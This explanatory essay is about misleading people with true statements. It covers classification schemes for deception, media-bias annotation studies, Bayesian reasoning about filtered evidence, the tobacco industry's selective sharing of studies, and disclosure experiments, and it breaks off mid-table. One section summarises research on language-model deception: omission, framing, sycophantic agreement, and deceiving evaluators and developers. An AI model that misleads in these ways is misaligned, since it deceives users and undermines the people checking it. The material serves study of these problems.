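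In a random sample of 155 biased sentences, Menzner and Leidner found loaded word choice in 58% and cherry-picking in only 6%. The low figure doesn't show that journalists rarely cherry-pick, because most of the sentences in the collection were there because BiasScanner had flagged them, and missing facts, unlike loaded words, usually aren't visible in a sentence. Menzner and Leidner warn that cherry-picking is hard to detect without more context. They also found no counterpart for it in a widely cited 2019 list of 18 propaganda techniques.

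### How a language model produces the false belief

In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sought a single scheme for AI problems that different groups of researchers had studied under different names, from invented citations to models that deceive their testers. They count any output as deceptive if it systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whether or not the model "intends" to. They then classify deceptive outputs in three ways.

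One way to classify misleading communication is by mechanism. Fabrication means producing false content. Omission means leaving out relevant true information, such as an important caveat. Pragmatic distortion means making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature, so it includes paltering.

They also record what the model misrepresents, which may be the outside world or the model's own certainty, reasoning, sources or abilities. For models that pursue goals, they add promises about future actions and claims about those goals.

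The remaining dimension is how goal-directed the behaviour is. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that wrongly tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may be giving a cheerful answer to keep the user engaged. The answer is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues call the behaviour strategic only if there is evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. They call it behavioural if it is a side effect of training. They treat these as two ends of a continuum, since weak goals may influence an answer without amounting to a plan.

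Shi and colleagues used the scheme to classify 50 existing benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. All 50 test for fabrication. Only 18%, or nine benchmarks, test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion:

- WOLF, which is based on the social deduction game Werewolf, includes a category for misdirection.
- ELEPHANT measures whether models flatter users by accepting their framing of a situation.
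- PersuSafety covers unethical persuasion strategies.

None of the three is mainly about pragmatic distortion. Most of the benchmarks (76%) concern deception of users, while only 16% concern deception of the people evaluating the model and 6% concern deception of its developers.

Shi and colleagues attribute the shortage to the difficulty of the work. To test for fabrication, a researcher needs the right answer, but to test for omission she has to specify what the model should have said, and to test for pragmatic distortion she has to judge what a reader would infer. They suggest that any benchmark that checks whether a model's facts are right could have a parallel version that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

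The exact percentages depend on how one team classified the benchmarks, and omission is hard to distinguish from pragmatic distortion. But moving benchmarks between those two categories would not change the main finding. At most 12 of the 50 benchmarks test for anything other than fabrication, and fewer if some test for both omission and pragmatic distortion. A model could therefore do well on most of them while misleading people with true statements. These figures describe the field as of April 2026, when the survey came out.

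### The leaflet under all four schemes

The drug company's leaflet read, "In two trials the drug halved the risk of heart attack. It is generally well tolerated." The table classifies the leaflet's four misleading moves under the schemes of Chisholm and Feehan, McCornack, Menzner and Leidner, and Shi and colleagues, in that order. The last column treats the leaflet as if a language model had written it. The classifications are interpretations of each scheme's definitions, and some moves could reasonably be classified differently.

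| The company's move | Effect on belief | Expectation broken | Media-bias type | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out three trials | Lets readers go without a true belief about the trials; creates a false one about the drug | Quantity | Cherry Picking | Omission or pragmatic distortion |
| Chooses "halved" | Creates a false belief that the benefit is large | Quantity or manner | Magnitude | Pragmatic distortion |
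| Leaves out that the patients were heart-attack survivors | Lets a false belief form or continue | Quantity or relation | No good match; Normalwashing is nearest | Omission |
| Writes "generally well tolerated" | Creates or maintains a false belief that side effects are minor | Manner and quantity | Magnitude and Vagueness | Pragmatic distortion, with omission of the figures |

None of the schemes classifies any of the company's statements as false, so McCornack's quality column and the column for fabrication would be empty. The schemes differ most in how they classify the three missing trials, which are the plainest case of selective disclosure in the leaflet.

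By the definitions of Shi and colleagues, leaving out the trials is omission, because the company failed to provide relevant true information. But the chart illustrating their scheme lists "selective evidence" as an example of pragmatic distortion. The chart also puts "missing context" under omission when the subject is the outside world, but puts real citations used out of context under pragmatic distortion. These examples don't exactly contradict each other, because a half-truth both says something and leaves something out, so people will classify it as distortion or omission depending on which part they look at.

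The Supreme Court's distinction in *Macquarie* would settle many such cases. A message would count as pragmatic distortion if what it leaves out makes one of its statements misleading, and as omission if it says nothing on the subject at all. The three missing trials would then be distortion, because leaving them out makes "in two trials" misleading. So would the missing fact about heart-attack survivors, because leaving it out makes "the risk of heart attack" misleading. Omission would cover only cases like a leaflet that never mentions side effects. This rule is clear, but it would shrink the omission category, which few benchmarks test as it is.

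"Halved" causes a different disagreement. It is easy to place in the media scheme, because Magnitude covers exaggeration. It fits McCornack's expectations less well, because the word is short, clear, true and relevant. The company arguably broke quantity by leaving out the starting risk of two in 100, but even if it had printed that figure, "halved" might still have made the benefit feel larger than "one fewer patient in 100". Grice's list works best when something is missing or obscure, and less well when a sender picks the more flattering of two equally clear ways to state a fact.

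The effect on belief also depends on who reads the leaflet. "Generally well tolerated" creates a false belief in a reader with no opinion about the drug's safety and confirms one in a reader who already assumed it was safe. A reader whose doctor had warned her about bleeding might even give up a true belief. Chisholm and Feehan would put the phrase in a different row for each of these readers, while the other three schemes would classify it the same way for all of them.

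### Do annotators apply the categories alike?

Even a well-chosen category is of little use if people apply it differently. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested how much the labels depend on the definition. In their study, 354 people in the United States each read six news articles from a pool of 300 and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias.

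All participants saw the same four category names, but the definitions varied. For each category, Wessel and colleagues wrote three definitions based on different research traditions, each in a short and a long version, and randomly assigned each participant one of the six. The long version added explanation and examples without changing the meaning.

The content of the definition affected the ratings in all four categories, most of all for linguistic bias. Participants told it meant loaded word choice gave an average rating of 3.8, those told it meant using grammar to hide who is responsible gave 3.4, and those told it meant demeaning labels gave 3.0. Longer versions of the definitions made almost no difference. Two research teams that both say they measure "linguistic bias" may therefore be measuring different things, and longer instructions will not make their results comparable.

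Context bias is the category closest to selective disclosure. Under one definition, an article has this bias if it leaves out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly, even if everything in it is technically true. A second definition covers giving one side less space or weaker arguments, and a third covers adding irrelevant details to stir emotion. Average ratings under the three definitions differed by at most 0.2 points, which might suggest that the choice of definition hardly matters.

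The agreement figures make that reading doubtful. For 15% of the article-definition pairs, Wessel and colleagues had ratings from at least two people. They measured agreement among these ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context bias. People who had read the same instructions barely agreed about which articles had context bias, so the similar averages don't mean they were all seeing the same thing. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings but didn't agree with one another more.

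A likely reason is that participants had only the article. Someone who reads that city spending on administration rose by 20% can't tell from the article that the city merely reclassified part of its budget, an omission the definition gives as an example. She has to guess whether something is missing, perhaps from the article's tone.

Wessel and colleagues also gave the task to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models. The models' ratings generally depended more on the definition than people's did. Changing the definition of context bias moved the models' average ratings by 0.7 to 0.8 points, more than three times as much as it moved people's. The researchers suspect that people partly fall back on a general idea of bias whatever the definition, while the models follow the wording more literally. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated strongly with each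 other (0.73 to 0.82), but the models' ratings correlated less with people's (0.26 to 0.51). A researcher who checks one model's labels against another's could therefore find that they agree on a judgement people don't share. GPT-4o and the two small models are now old, and newer models may do better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent of the four, showed the same pattern.

Wessel and colleagues tested categories of media bias, so their figures don't apply directly to the schemes for deception. But an annotator choosing between omission and pragmatic distortion has the same uncertainty about what is missing, and the scheme's own examples don't clearly separate the two categories.

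### Choosing a scheme

Chisholm and Feehan's scheme is the most useful for assigning responsibility, because it separates a false belief the company created from one it left alone. A patient who sued over the leaflet would need to draw a similar distinction. The scheme is less useful for counting cases, because the classification can change from reader to reader.

McCornack's expectations suit someone who can still question the speaker. A buyer, for example, can repeat a question if the answer is off the point, or ask what a vague phrase means. A reader of a finished text can't do this, and can't know what the writer left out. Menzner and Leidner's scheme is the most practical for a large news archive, as long as nobody treats its count of cherry-picking as an estimate of how often journalists cherry-pick.

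Shi and colleagues' scheme fits the testing of AI systems best because it shows which kinds of deception existing tests miss. Unlike the newspaper reader, a tester can give the model all five trial reports and see which ones it leaves out. She should decide beforehand how to label half-truths and publish the exact definition. When a model does the labelling, Wessel and colleagues also recommend running it with at least two definitions and reporting how much the results change.

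Before choosing a label in any scheme, a researcher should write down which fact is missing, whether the sender had it, and which conclusion it would change. Another researcher could then check her judgement or translate it into a different scheme, which a label such as "omission" would not allow on its own.

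## How can true evidence lead a careful reasoner to a false conclusion?

A sender can mislead an audience that reasons correctly if the audience is wrong about how he chose the evidence. Basic probability theory shows where that mistake enters the reasoning and how much it affects the conclusion.

### The same three heads

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and that the biased kind lands heads 80% of the time. A head has a probability of 0.8 if the coin is biased and 0.5 if it is fair. The likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, measures how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner updates her odds that the coin is biased by multiplying them by this ratio. One head therefore moves even odds to 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62% that the coin is biased. A tail has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so it lowers her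 odds.

Now a sender tosses the coin ten times out of sight and shows the audience three of the tosses, all heads. If the audience takes these at face value, each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.6. The odds become about 4.1 to 1, so the audience is 80% confident that the coin is biased.

This would be correct if the sender had promised beforehand to show the first three tosses, whatever they were. But he wants the audience to believe in the biased coin, so he shows three heads whenever he has them. The audience has learned only that at least three of the ten tosses were heads. That happens 99.99% of the time with a biased coin and 94.5% of the time with a fair one. The ratio is about 1.06, so the audience's belief in the biased coin should be 51%.

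Both calculations use the same three heads. In the first, the audience asks how probable the heads were. In the second, it asks how probable it was that the sender would show three heads, which he could nearly always have done even with a fair coin.

The Monty Hall problem confuses people for the same reason. A contestant picks door 1 of three, knowing that one door hides $100,000. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers her door 3 instead. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) points out that the right choice depends on how the host decides which door to open. He compares three hosts, whose rules give the following chances.

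| The host's rule | Chance he opens door 2 if the money is behind door 1 | Chance he opens door 2 if the money is behind door 3 | What the contestant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open an empty door she didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | Switch, and win two times in three |
| Always open door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | Either, since the doors are equally good |
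| Open an empty door only if she has picked the money | 1/2 | 0 | Stay, and win for certain |

The contestant sees the same empty room in every case. People who insist that the odds are even consider only that the room is empty and forget that the host chose to show it.

### Using all the evidence

An audience that settles on 80% violates what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence. Under this rule, anyone estimating the probability of a hypothesis should use all the relevant evidence they have (Schurz, 2025, *The requirement of total evidence*). The audience knows that three tosses landed heads and that somebody who wanted to show heads picked them out, but the 80% figure uses only the first of these facts.

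Deductive logic does not require a reasoner to consider all the available evidence, as Patrick Suppes pointed out in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966), because a valid argument from true premises stays valid whatever else one learns. In probabilistic reasoning, a further fact can reverse the conclusion, so a sender can mislead with true statements by withholding that fact. Suppes was wary of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 version of the total evidence requirement, which called for an explicit list of all the evidence, because working scientists often leave data out when using it all would be unwieldy.

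One argument for using all the evidence, even when part of it supports a more agreeable conclusion, is that coherent beliefs already take account of everything a person is certain of. Schurz finds this too weak, since real people estimate probabilities from whichever facts they happen to remember, and someone could restore coherence by suppressing an unwelcome fact. He prefers a proof by the statistician I. J. Good, and illustrates it with a person packing for a mountain trip.

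It rains there one day in five. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2, and he should leave it at home. But if the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the umbrella's expected value is 2.8. If the barometer hasn't fallen, he should still leave the umbrella at home. Someone who looks at the barometer can always do what he would have done without looking, and sometimes he can do better. Good's proof generalizes this to any set of actions and any preferences: using more evidence never lowers the expected result, provided that getting it takes almost no effort or money.

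As Kotzen notes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, a person's evidence often includes information about how it was collected, although philosophers disagree about exactly how to take that information into account. In one of his examples, which goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, every fish in a catch is longer than ten inches. This seems to suggest that the lake has no small fish, until one learns that small fish would have slipped through the net. The net filtered the catch as thoroughly as the sender filtered the tosses, although nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

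### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's essay describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things, but he can leave out some of what he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. If the listener takes every such point at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything. Yudkowsky's solution is for her to update both on the stamp and on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule chose to mention it.

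As a result, her belief should rise during the sales talk for as long as the arguer keeps producing points, because each one shows that he had not already run out. It should then drop sharply when he stops. Yudkowsky explained this in a reply to a reader.

In the coin example, suppose the sender shows every head he has, one at a time, and no tails. After seeing six heads, the audience knows only that at least six of the ten tosses were heads, and it should put the probability that the coin is biased at 72%. If the sender then puts the coin away, the audience knows that the other four tosses were tails and should lower the probability to 30%. An interruption at the same point would not justify lowering it, because he might have had more heads to show.

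An argument for a conclusion can count as evidence against it. People sometimes become more confident in their view after hearing an argument against it, and *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, questions whether this is always irrational. If they expected the other side's best argument and heard a weak one, they may reasonably conclude that the other side has nothing better.

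That reasoning is easy to abuse. Every argument was selected by somebody, so a person could dismiss any argument she disliked by pointing that out. Yudkowsky warns that someone annoyed by a contrary argument has usually followed the dispute already and knows her own side's strongest points. She has no reason to suppose that unheard points favour her side, so the contrary argument still counts as evidence against her view. The warning about filters applies mostly to people who are hearing about a question for the first time, and from only one side.

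### What it helps to know about the filter

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack M. Davis's sequel to Yudkowsky's essay, describes a coin that favours either heads or tails, landing on that side two-thirds of the time. A reporter tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If she would have reported those three tosses whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If she reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the probability is 6%.

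Davis concludes that a reasoner who knows the reporter's rule will never be misled, while one who is mistaken about it can be badly misled. "Never" is too strong, because even unfiltered evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion by chance. But a sender can't, on average, shift an informed audience's belief in his favour.

In the example with ten tosses and three heads, an audience that knows the sender's rule raises its belief that the coin is biased from 50% to 51% about 97% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of coin. In the remaining cases, the sender can't produce three heads, and that belief falls to about one in 700. The frequent small rises and rare large falls cancel out, so the average belief stays at exactly 50%. An audience that ignores how the heads were selected goes to 80% nearly every time, even if the coin is fair. Economists extend what an audience infers from a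 sender's silence into a prediction called unraveling, in which almost every sender ends up disclosing.

However, an audience that knows how the sender filters the evidence still doesn't know what was left out. If it could see all ten tosses, eight heads would raise its belief that the coin is biased to 87%, and five heads would lower it to 10%. The sender shows three heads in both cases, so the audience, though not misled, learns almost nothing and can only put the probability at 51%.

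The audience must know the number of tosses to make this correction, but often only the sender knows it. The table shows how much evidence three heads provide when the sender discloses them whenever he can.

| Tosses the sender made | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.10 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 20 | 1.0002 | 50% |

An audience could know the sender's bias and his rule for choosing, and still arrive at 80% because it assumed he had tossed the coin three times. If it thinks three and ten tosses are equally likely, it will arrive at 59%. That estimate is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and its errors would balance out across many senders of both kinds. But the estimate is too high nearly every time when the sender always tosses ten times.

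Readers of the drug leaflet had this problem because they couldn't tell from "in two trials" how many the company had run. Suppose one in five trials of a useless drug looks successful by luck. If the company ran only two trials, both would look successful 4% of the time, so two successes would be impressive. If it ran five, it would have at least two successes to print 26% of the time, and if it ran twenty, 93% of the time. Astronomers have worried for a century about a similar problem, in which a survey misses faint objects and leaves no record of how many it missed. KIPAC's *Notes*, from a statistics course, call this truncation.

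Gathering more evidence doesn't correct for a filter that all of it has passed through. Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, consider a reader who estimates the size of an effect from journals that publish only statistically significant results. Her estimate converges on the true value as studies accumulate if she allows for the filter correctly. If she treats the published studies as an ordinary sample, it converges on an exaggerated value, and she becomes more and more certain of it.

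Heesen and Bright are fairly optimistic about experts. They argue that a scientist doesn't need to know in advance how journals filter results. As long as she takes seriously the possibility that they do, the pattern of published effect sizes will gradually reveal the filter. They also prove that a filter can occasionally help her. If reading each study takes some effort, and she only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative, a journal that prints only very extreme results may save her enough time to outweigh the lost information. They admit that this case is contrived. In a more typical case, where she has to estimate the size of the effect, she does better if journals publish everything, unless reading takes a great deal of effort.

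They worry more about go-betweens, their term for people such as journalists and civil servants who pass research on to everybody else. Few go-betweens know a field well enough to guess what its journals have left out, so they are more likely to take published results at face value. The argument doesn't establish how much real journals leave out, but it implies that a field could mislead the public even if its own members are never fooled.

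### When everyone filters a little

Evidence can also be filtered without anyone intending to mislead. Davis imagines a city dominated by a political faction, the Greens. A third of all facts favor the Greens, a third favor their rivals, the Blues, and a third favor neither. Anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones loses friends and promotions. Honest people who want to keep their jobs therefore leave out some of the Blue facts, though everything they report is true.

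Davis uses entropy to measure how evenly people mention nine relevant facts when they discuss an issue in public. Complete reporting scores 3.17. Green partisans, who suppress all three Blue facts, score 2.58. The cautious honest people score 3.03, because each of them can risk mentioning a different Blue fact, so all three come up, though less often than the other facts. A reader objected that this measure ignores which facts are missing. Six facts that lean towards the Greens score the same 2.58 as six balanced ones, although the balanced six would be a much better guide. The objection seems right, so Davis's scores probably understate the harm. Davis also asks readers to be sceptical of his assumptions.

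He concludes from the coin example that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", meaning that people who can't safely report everything should at least say what they are leaving out, so that others can correct for it.

### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, published "Cancer by the Carton". A year later, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the big American tobacco companies met and agreed to use science to counter such findings. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by the well-known geneticist C. C. Little. The committee sent a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It stressed the research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. The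 companies' own research had already linked smoking to various health risks.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented this campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using documents released in lawsuits. They could show what the industry intended, but it is harder to show that the campaign worked. Smoking was an ingrained habit, even among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow without the campaign. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether selective sharing could have such an effect by itself.

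The model has a group of scientists comparing two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on a fixed number of patients. The others use the old one, and learn nothing new.
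2. The scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Policymakers, who do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment, update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist looks at all the scientists' results, picks out those in which the new treatment happened to do badly, and sends only those to every policymaker.

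The propagandist never invents, alters or suppresses a study, and he has no influence on the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists all became at least 99% sure of the truth. Without the propagandist, the policymakers usually came to believe the truth too, a little later than the scientists. When he was included, the policymakers became nearly certain under many settings that the old treatment was better.

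The propagandist succeeds because small studies of a small effect often come out wrong. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about a quarter of honest ten-patient studies will show it failing more often than it succeeds. With a thousand patients per study, fewer than one in a thousand studies will. The propagandist therefore did worse when studies were larger, when the new treatment was much better than the old, and when each policymaker listened to more scientists. Adding scientists whom the policymakers didn't listen to often helped him, because they produced more misleading results for him to pass on.

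Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war in which, on average, each round the scientists multiply a policymaker's belief in the truth by a factor above 1 and the propagandist multiplies it by a factor below 1. While the product of the two factors is below 1, each round of good research moves her further from the truth. Earlier work on such models had found that a long debate can protect scientists from settling too soon on the wrong answer, but when a propagandist is active, the same debate can harm the public.

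In a second version, the propagandist runs his own studies honestly but publishes only those that suit him. His best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he could run one large study, but it would almost certainly favour the new treatment and be useless to him. If he instead ran 1,000 studies of one patient each, he could publish the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's studies is often the better strategy, because it is cheap and nobody can dismiss the research as the industry's own.

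The tobacco committee also paid for sound research on other subjects. It supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. This true and important finding helped the industry by giving people something else to blame. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction". It argues that harms from most products come from both their design and their users' behaviour, so a company can play down its product's role by promoting research on the users.

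A third version replaces the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair. In each round she reports one study for each side, much as American broadcasters between 1949 and 1987 had to give both sides of a controversy roughly equal time. Policymakers who relied on her still approached the truth, but far more slowly than if she had reported everything. Her balance never helped them, and they often learned more slowly than if she had picked two studies at random. Outside models, many people can also do the selecting. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the Dangers of Misrepresenting Scientific Evidence Online* describes a study of 5 million tweets about masks, in which science journalists and conspiracy theorists both promoted some studies and disparaged others, creating two opposing bodies of evidence.

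### How far the model goes

Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't show what happened with tobacco, but they argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reason to think the strategy was an important cause of the delay. The second claim seems less safe than the first. The model shows that the industry could have misled policymakers without any bad science, but not how many years of delay it caused.

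Some of the propagandist's power also comes from repetition, because a policymaker who hears about a study from both its author and the propagandist may count it twice. When the researchers removed this double-counting, the results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists.

A more serious limit is that the policymakers take every study at face value, like the audience that went to 80% on three heads, even though Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. If a policymaker knew that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable study, and how many studies there were, she could infer that all the others were favourable and would not be misled. So the model describes people who don't know that they are reading a selection, or don't allow for it.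 Many of the doctors who opened the pamphlet in 1954 may well have been such people, though how far real people make such allowances is a question for experiments.

The researchers suggest that policymakers could account for filtering when they update their beliefs, or spot a propagandist by comparing his results with everyone else's. But they caution that crude versions of these methods can backfire. In another model, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can split a community into camps that never agree.

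## Do people see through what is left out?

The policymakers in the tobacco model took every study at face value. Economists usually assume instead that the audience draws the right conclusion from both what a sender shows and what he leaves out. They therefore predict that senders will end up hiding almost nothing, a result called unraveling.

### Why silence should give a seller away

Suppose an inspector grades every seller's product from 1 to 5 and records the grade on a certificate. Each grade is equally common. A seller can show buyers his certificate or withhold it, but he can't alter it. Buyers know that every seller has a certificate, and they pay more for a product they expect to be better.

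If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect the average grade, 3. That can't last:

1. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 are better than buyers expect, so they show their certificates.
2. The silent sellers now have grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. A seller with a 3 does better by showing it.
3. That leaves the 1s and 2s, who average 1.5, so the 2s show theirs.
4. Only the 1s are left. Buyers take silence to mean a 1, and a seller with a 1 gains nothing by showing or hiding it.

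Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this unraveling argument in 1981. No time has to pass between the steps, because a seller with a 2 can work out in advance where the chain ends.

If real markets worked like this, many disclosure laws would be unnecessary. A government would only have to make sure that certificates were genuine and cheap to show, because sellers would then disclose out of self-interest.

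### Where the chain breaks

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a certificate. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they can't be sure, sellers with bad grades can gain by hiding them. Suppose a third of the sellers were never graded, though their products are as good on average as everyone else's. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the silent sellers' products average about 2.3. A seller with a 2 therefore does better by hiding it, while a seller with a 3 does better by showing it, so the chain stops there. Buyers who understand this aren't fooled on average, but they can't tell a bad product from an untested one, so untested sellers get less than their products are worth on average. A seller may even avoid testing his product so that he never has a result to explain.

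Showing the certificate may also cost something. At step 3, a seller with a 2 gains only half a grade by showing it. If showing it costs more than half a grade is worth, he keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell him from the sellers with a 1.

Buyers may also be naive and read nothing into silence. They then still expect a 3, so every seller with a 1 or a 2 can safely say nothing.

In practice, disclosure is far from complete, as Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) illustrate in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Film studios sometimes withhold weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't fully infer from this that the films tend to be worse.

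But sellers with good news sometimes stay silent too. According to studies cited in *Silence is Safest* (2018), an article about senders who are unsure what their audience prefers, the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, while middling ones are the most likely. The restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't display them either. A customer who applied the theory strictly would wrongly conclude that these restaurants had the worst hygiene.

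You can't tell from an empty restaurant window why no grade is posted. The owner may have no grade, may not want the bother of posting it, or may be counting on customers being too naive to suspect a bad one. A laboratory experiment can rule out the first two explanations and test whether people are naive in this way.

### The secret number

Jin and colleagues turned the certificate story into a game, played by 324 people at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or withhold it, and the other player then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and guessers earned more when it was closer to the truth. The setup strongly favored unraveling because everybody knew that each number was equally likely, that senders always had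 a number, and that reports were free and always truthful.

One group of participants kept the same role and never learned how a round turned out. A second group switched roles at random and didn't learn the results either. A third switched roles and saw the secret number after every round. Jin and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2021, but these figures come from the 2018 revision of the working paper.

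| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
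| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Only the upper steps of the chain worked well. Senders with a 4 or a 5 nearly always reported it, but more than half of those with a 2 kept it hidden in the groups without feedback. Silence served them better, because a silent sender could expect a guess of about 2.2, rather than the 2 he would have got by reporting his number.

The guessers were only partly naive. Someone who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3, and the right answer in the first group was 1.7. The average guess was 2.2, about 60% of the way from 3 to 1.7. But guessers varied widely, and Jin and colleagues estimate that most were either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all.

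After the last round, the researchers asked participants what they thought the other side had been doing. Senders in the first group believed that guessers responded to silence with a guess of 2.3, which was almost exactly right. Guessers believed that senders had reported only 27% of their 2s, when they had reported 42%, so they thought senders hid more 2s than they did. In the groups that switched roles, people still understood guessers better when they were sending than they understood senders when they were guessing.

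Raising the stakes tenfold in an extra round didn't reduce the error much, and neither did showing people how often senders had reported each number. But guessers who got feedback after every round overrated silent senders by only 0.03 in the last 15 rounds, against 0.59 for those with fixed roles and no feedback. Jin and colleagues conclude that voluntary disclosure may work for qualities a buyer soon discovers, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. It is less likely to work for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which most customers never find out about.

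A natural remedy is to make the omission more obvious. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) gave senders two secret numbers instead of one, so that a sender could show one and visibly hold back the other. Senders disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% when they had only one number. They disclosed more because they expected the audience to be more suspicious, an expectation they reported when asked. But the audience was no more suspicious than before, and its guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3 in both versions.

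### Evidence that people know is missing

People might overrate a silent sender because they misjudge his motives. Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) removes this explanation with an experiment in which a computer did the filtering and nobody was trying to persuade anyone. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from numerical clues. The computer passed on the clues that agreed with a participant's first impression and held back others. Participants knew this, so they could have allowed for the missing clues.

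Many participants in Enke's experiment averaged only the clues they could see. If someone sees three high numbers and knows that the computer has held back low ones, her estimate should be below the average of the three. Enke's follow-up treatments suggest that many participants never thought of the missing clues. The mistake was also more common when the problem required more calculation.

Warning people about selective disclosure may therefore not be enough. A reader of the drug leaflet who has learned that companies choose which trials to show may still base her opinion on the two in front of her, because those are the ones she can think about.

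### Selection compared with concealment

In the secret-number game, a sender could hide evidence only by leaving a visible gap. Farina and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the sender can fill that gap with something better.

Their experiment used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow and held balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn held 45% As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn held 10% As, 20% Bs, 25% Cs and 45% Ds. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the audience up to K of those balls. The audience then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the urn was to be red. The sender's score for the round was that estimate, whatever the urn's colour, while the audience earned more for a more accurate estimate.

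The researchers set K at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50, which made six versions. Each of 414 students at Columbia and New York University played one version for 30 rounds. Everybody knew K and N, and after each round both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender could have shown. The results come from the last 15 rounds, after people had had time to learn.

The researchers predicted how much the audience would learn by assuming that senders show their best K balls and that audiences take this into account. They measured learning by the correlation between the urn's colour and the audience's guesses, which is 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the colour and 1 if they always match it.

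The prediction is that some selection can help an audience that understands it, while a lot of selection destroys nearly all the information. Suppose the sender can show three balls. If he draws only three, he will have three As just 9% of the time, even from the red urn. If he draws ten, he will have at least three As 90% of the time from the red urn but only 7% of the time from the yellow one, so three As are strong evidence of red and anything worse is strong evidence of yellow. If he draws 50, he can show three As 89% of the time even from the yellow urn, so they are very weak evidence of red.

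The table compares the prediction with two measurements. "In the messages" is what an ideal reader could have learned if she had known how senders really behaved. "In the guesses" is what the actual audience learned.

| Balls shown (K) | Balls seen (N) | Predicted | In the messages | In the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
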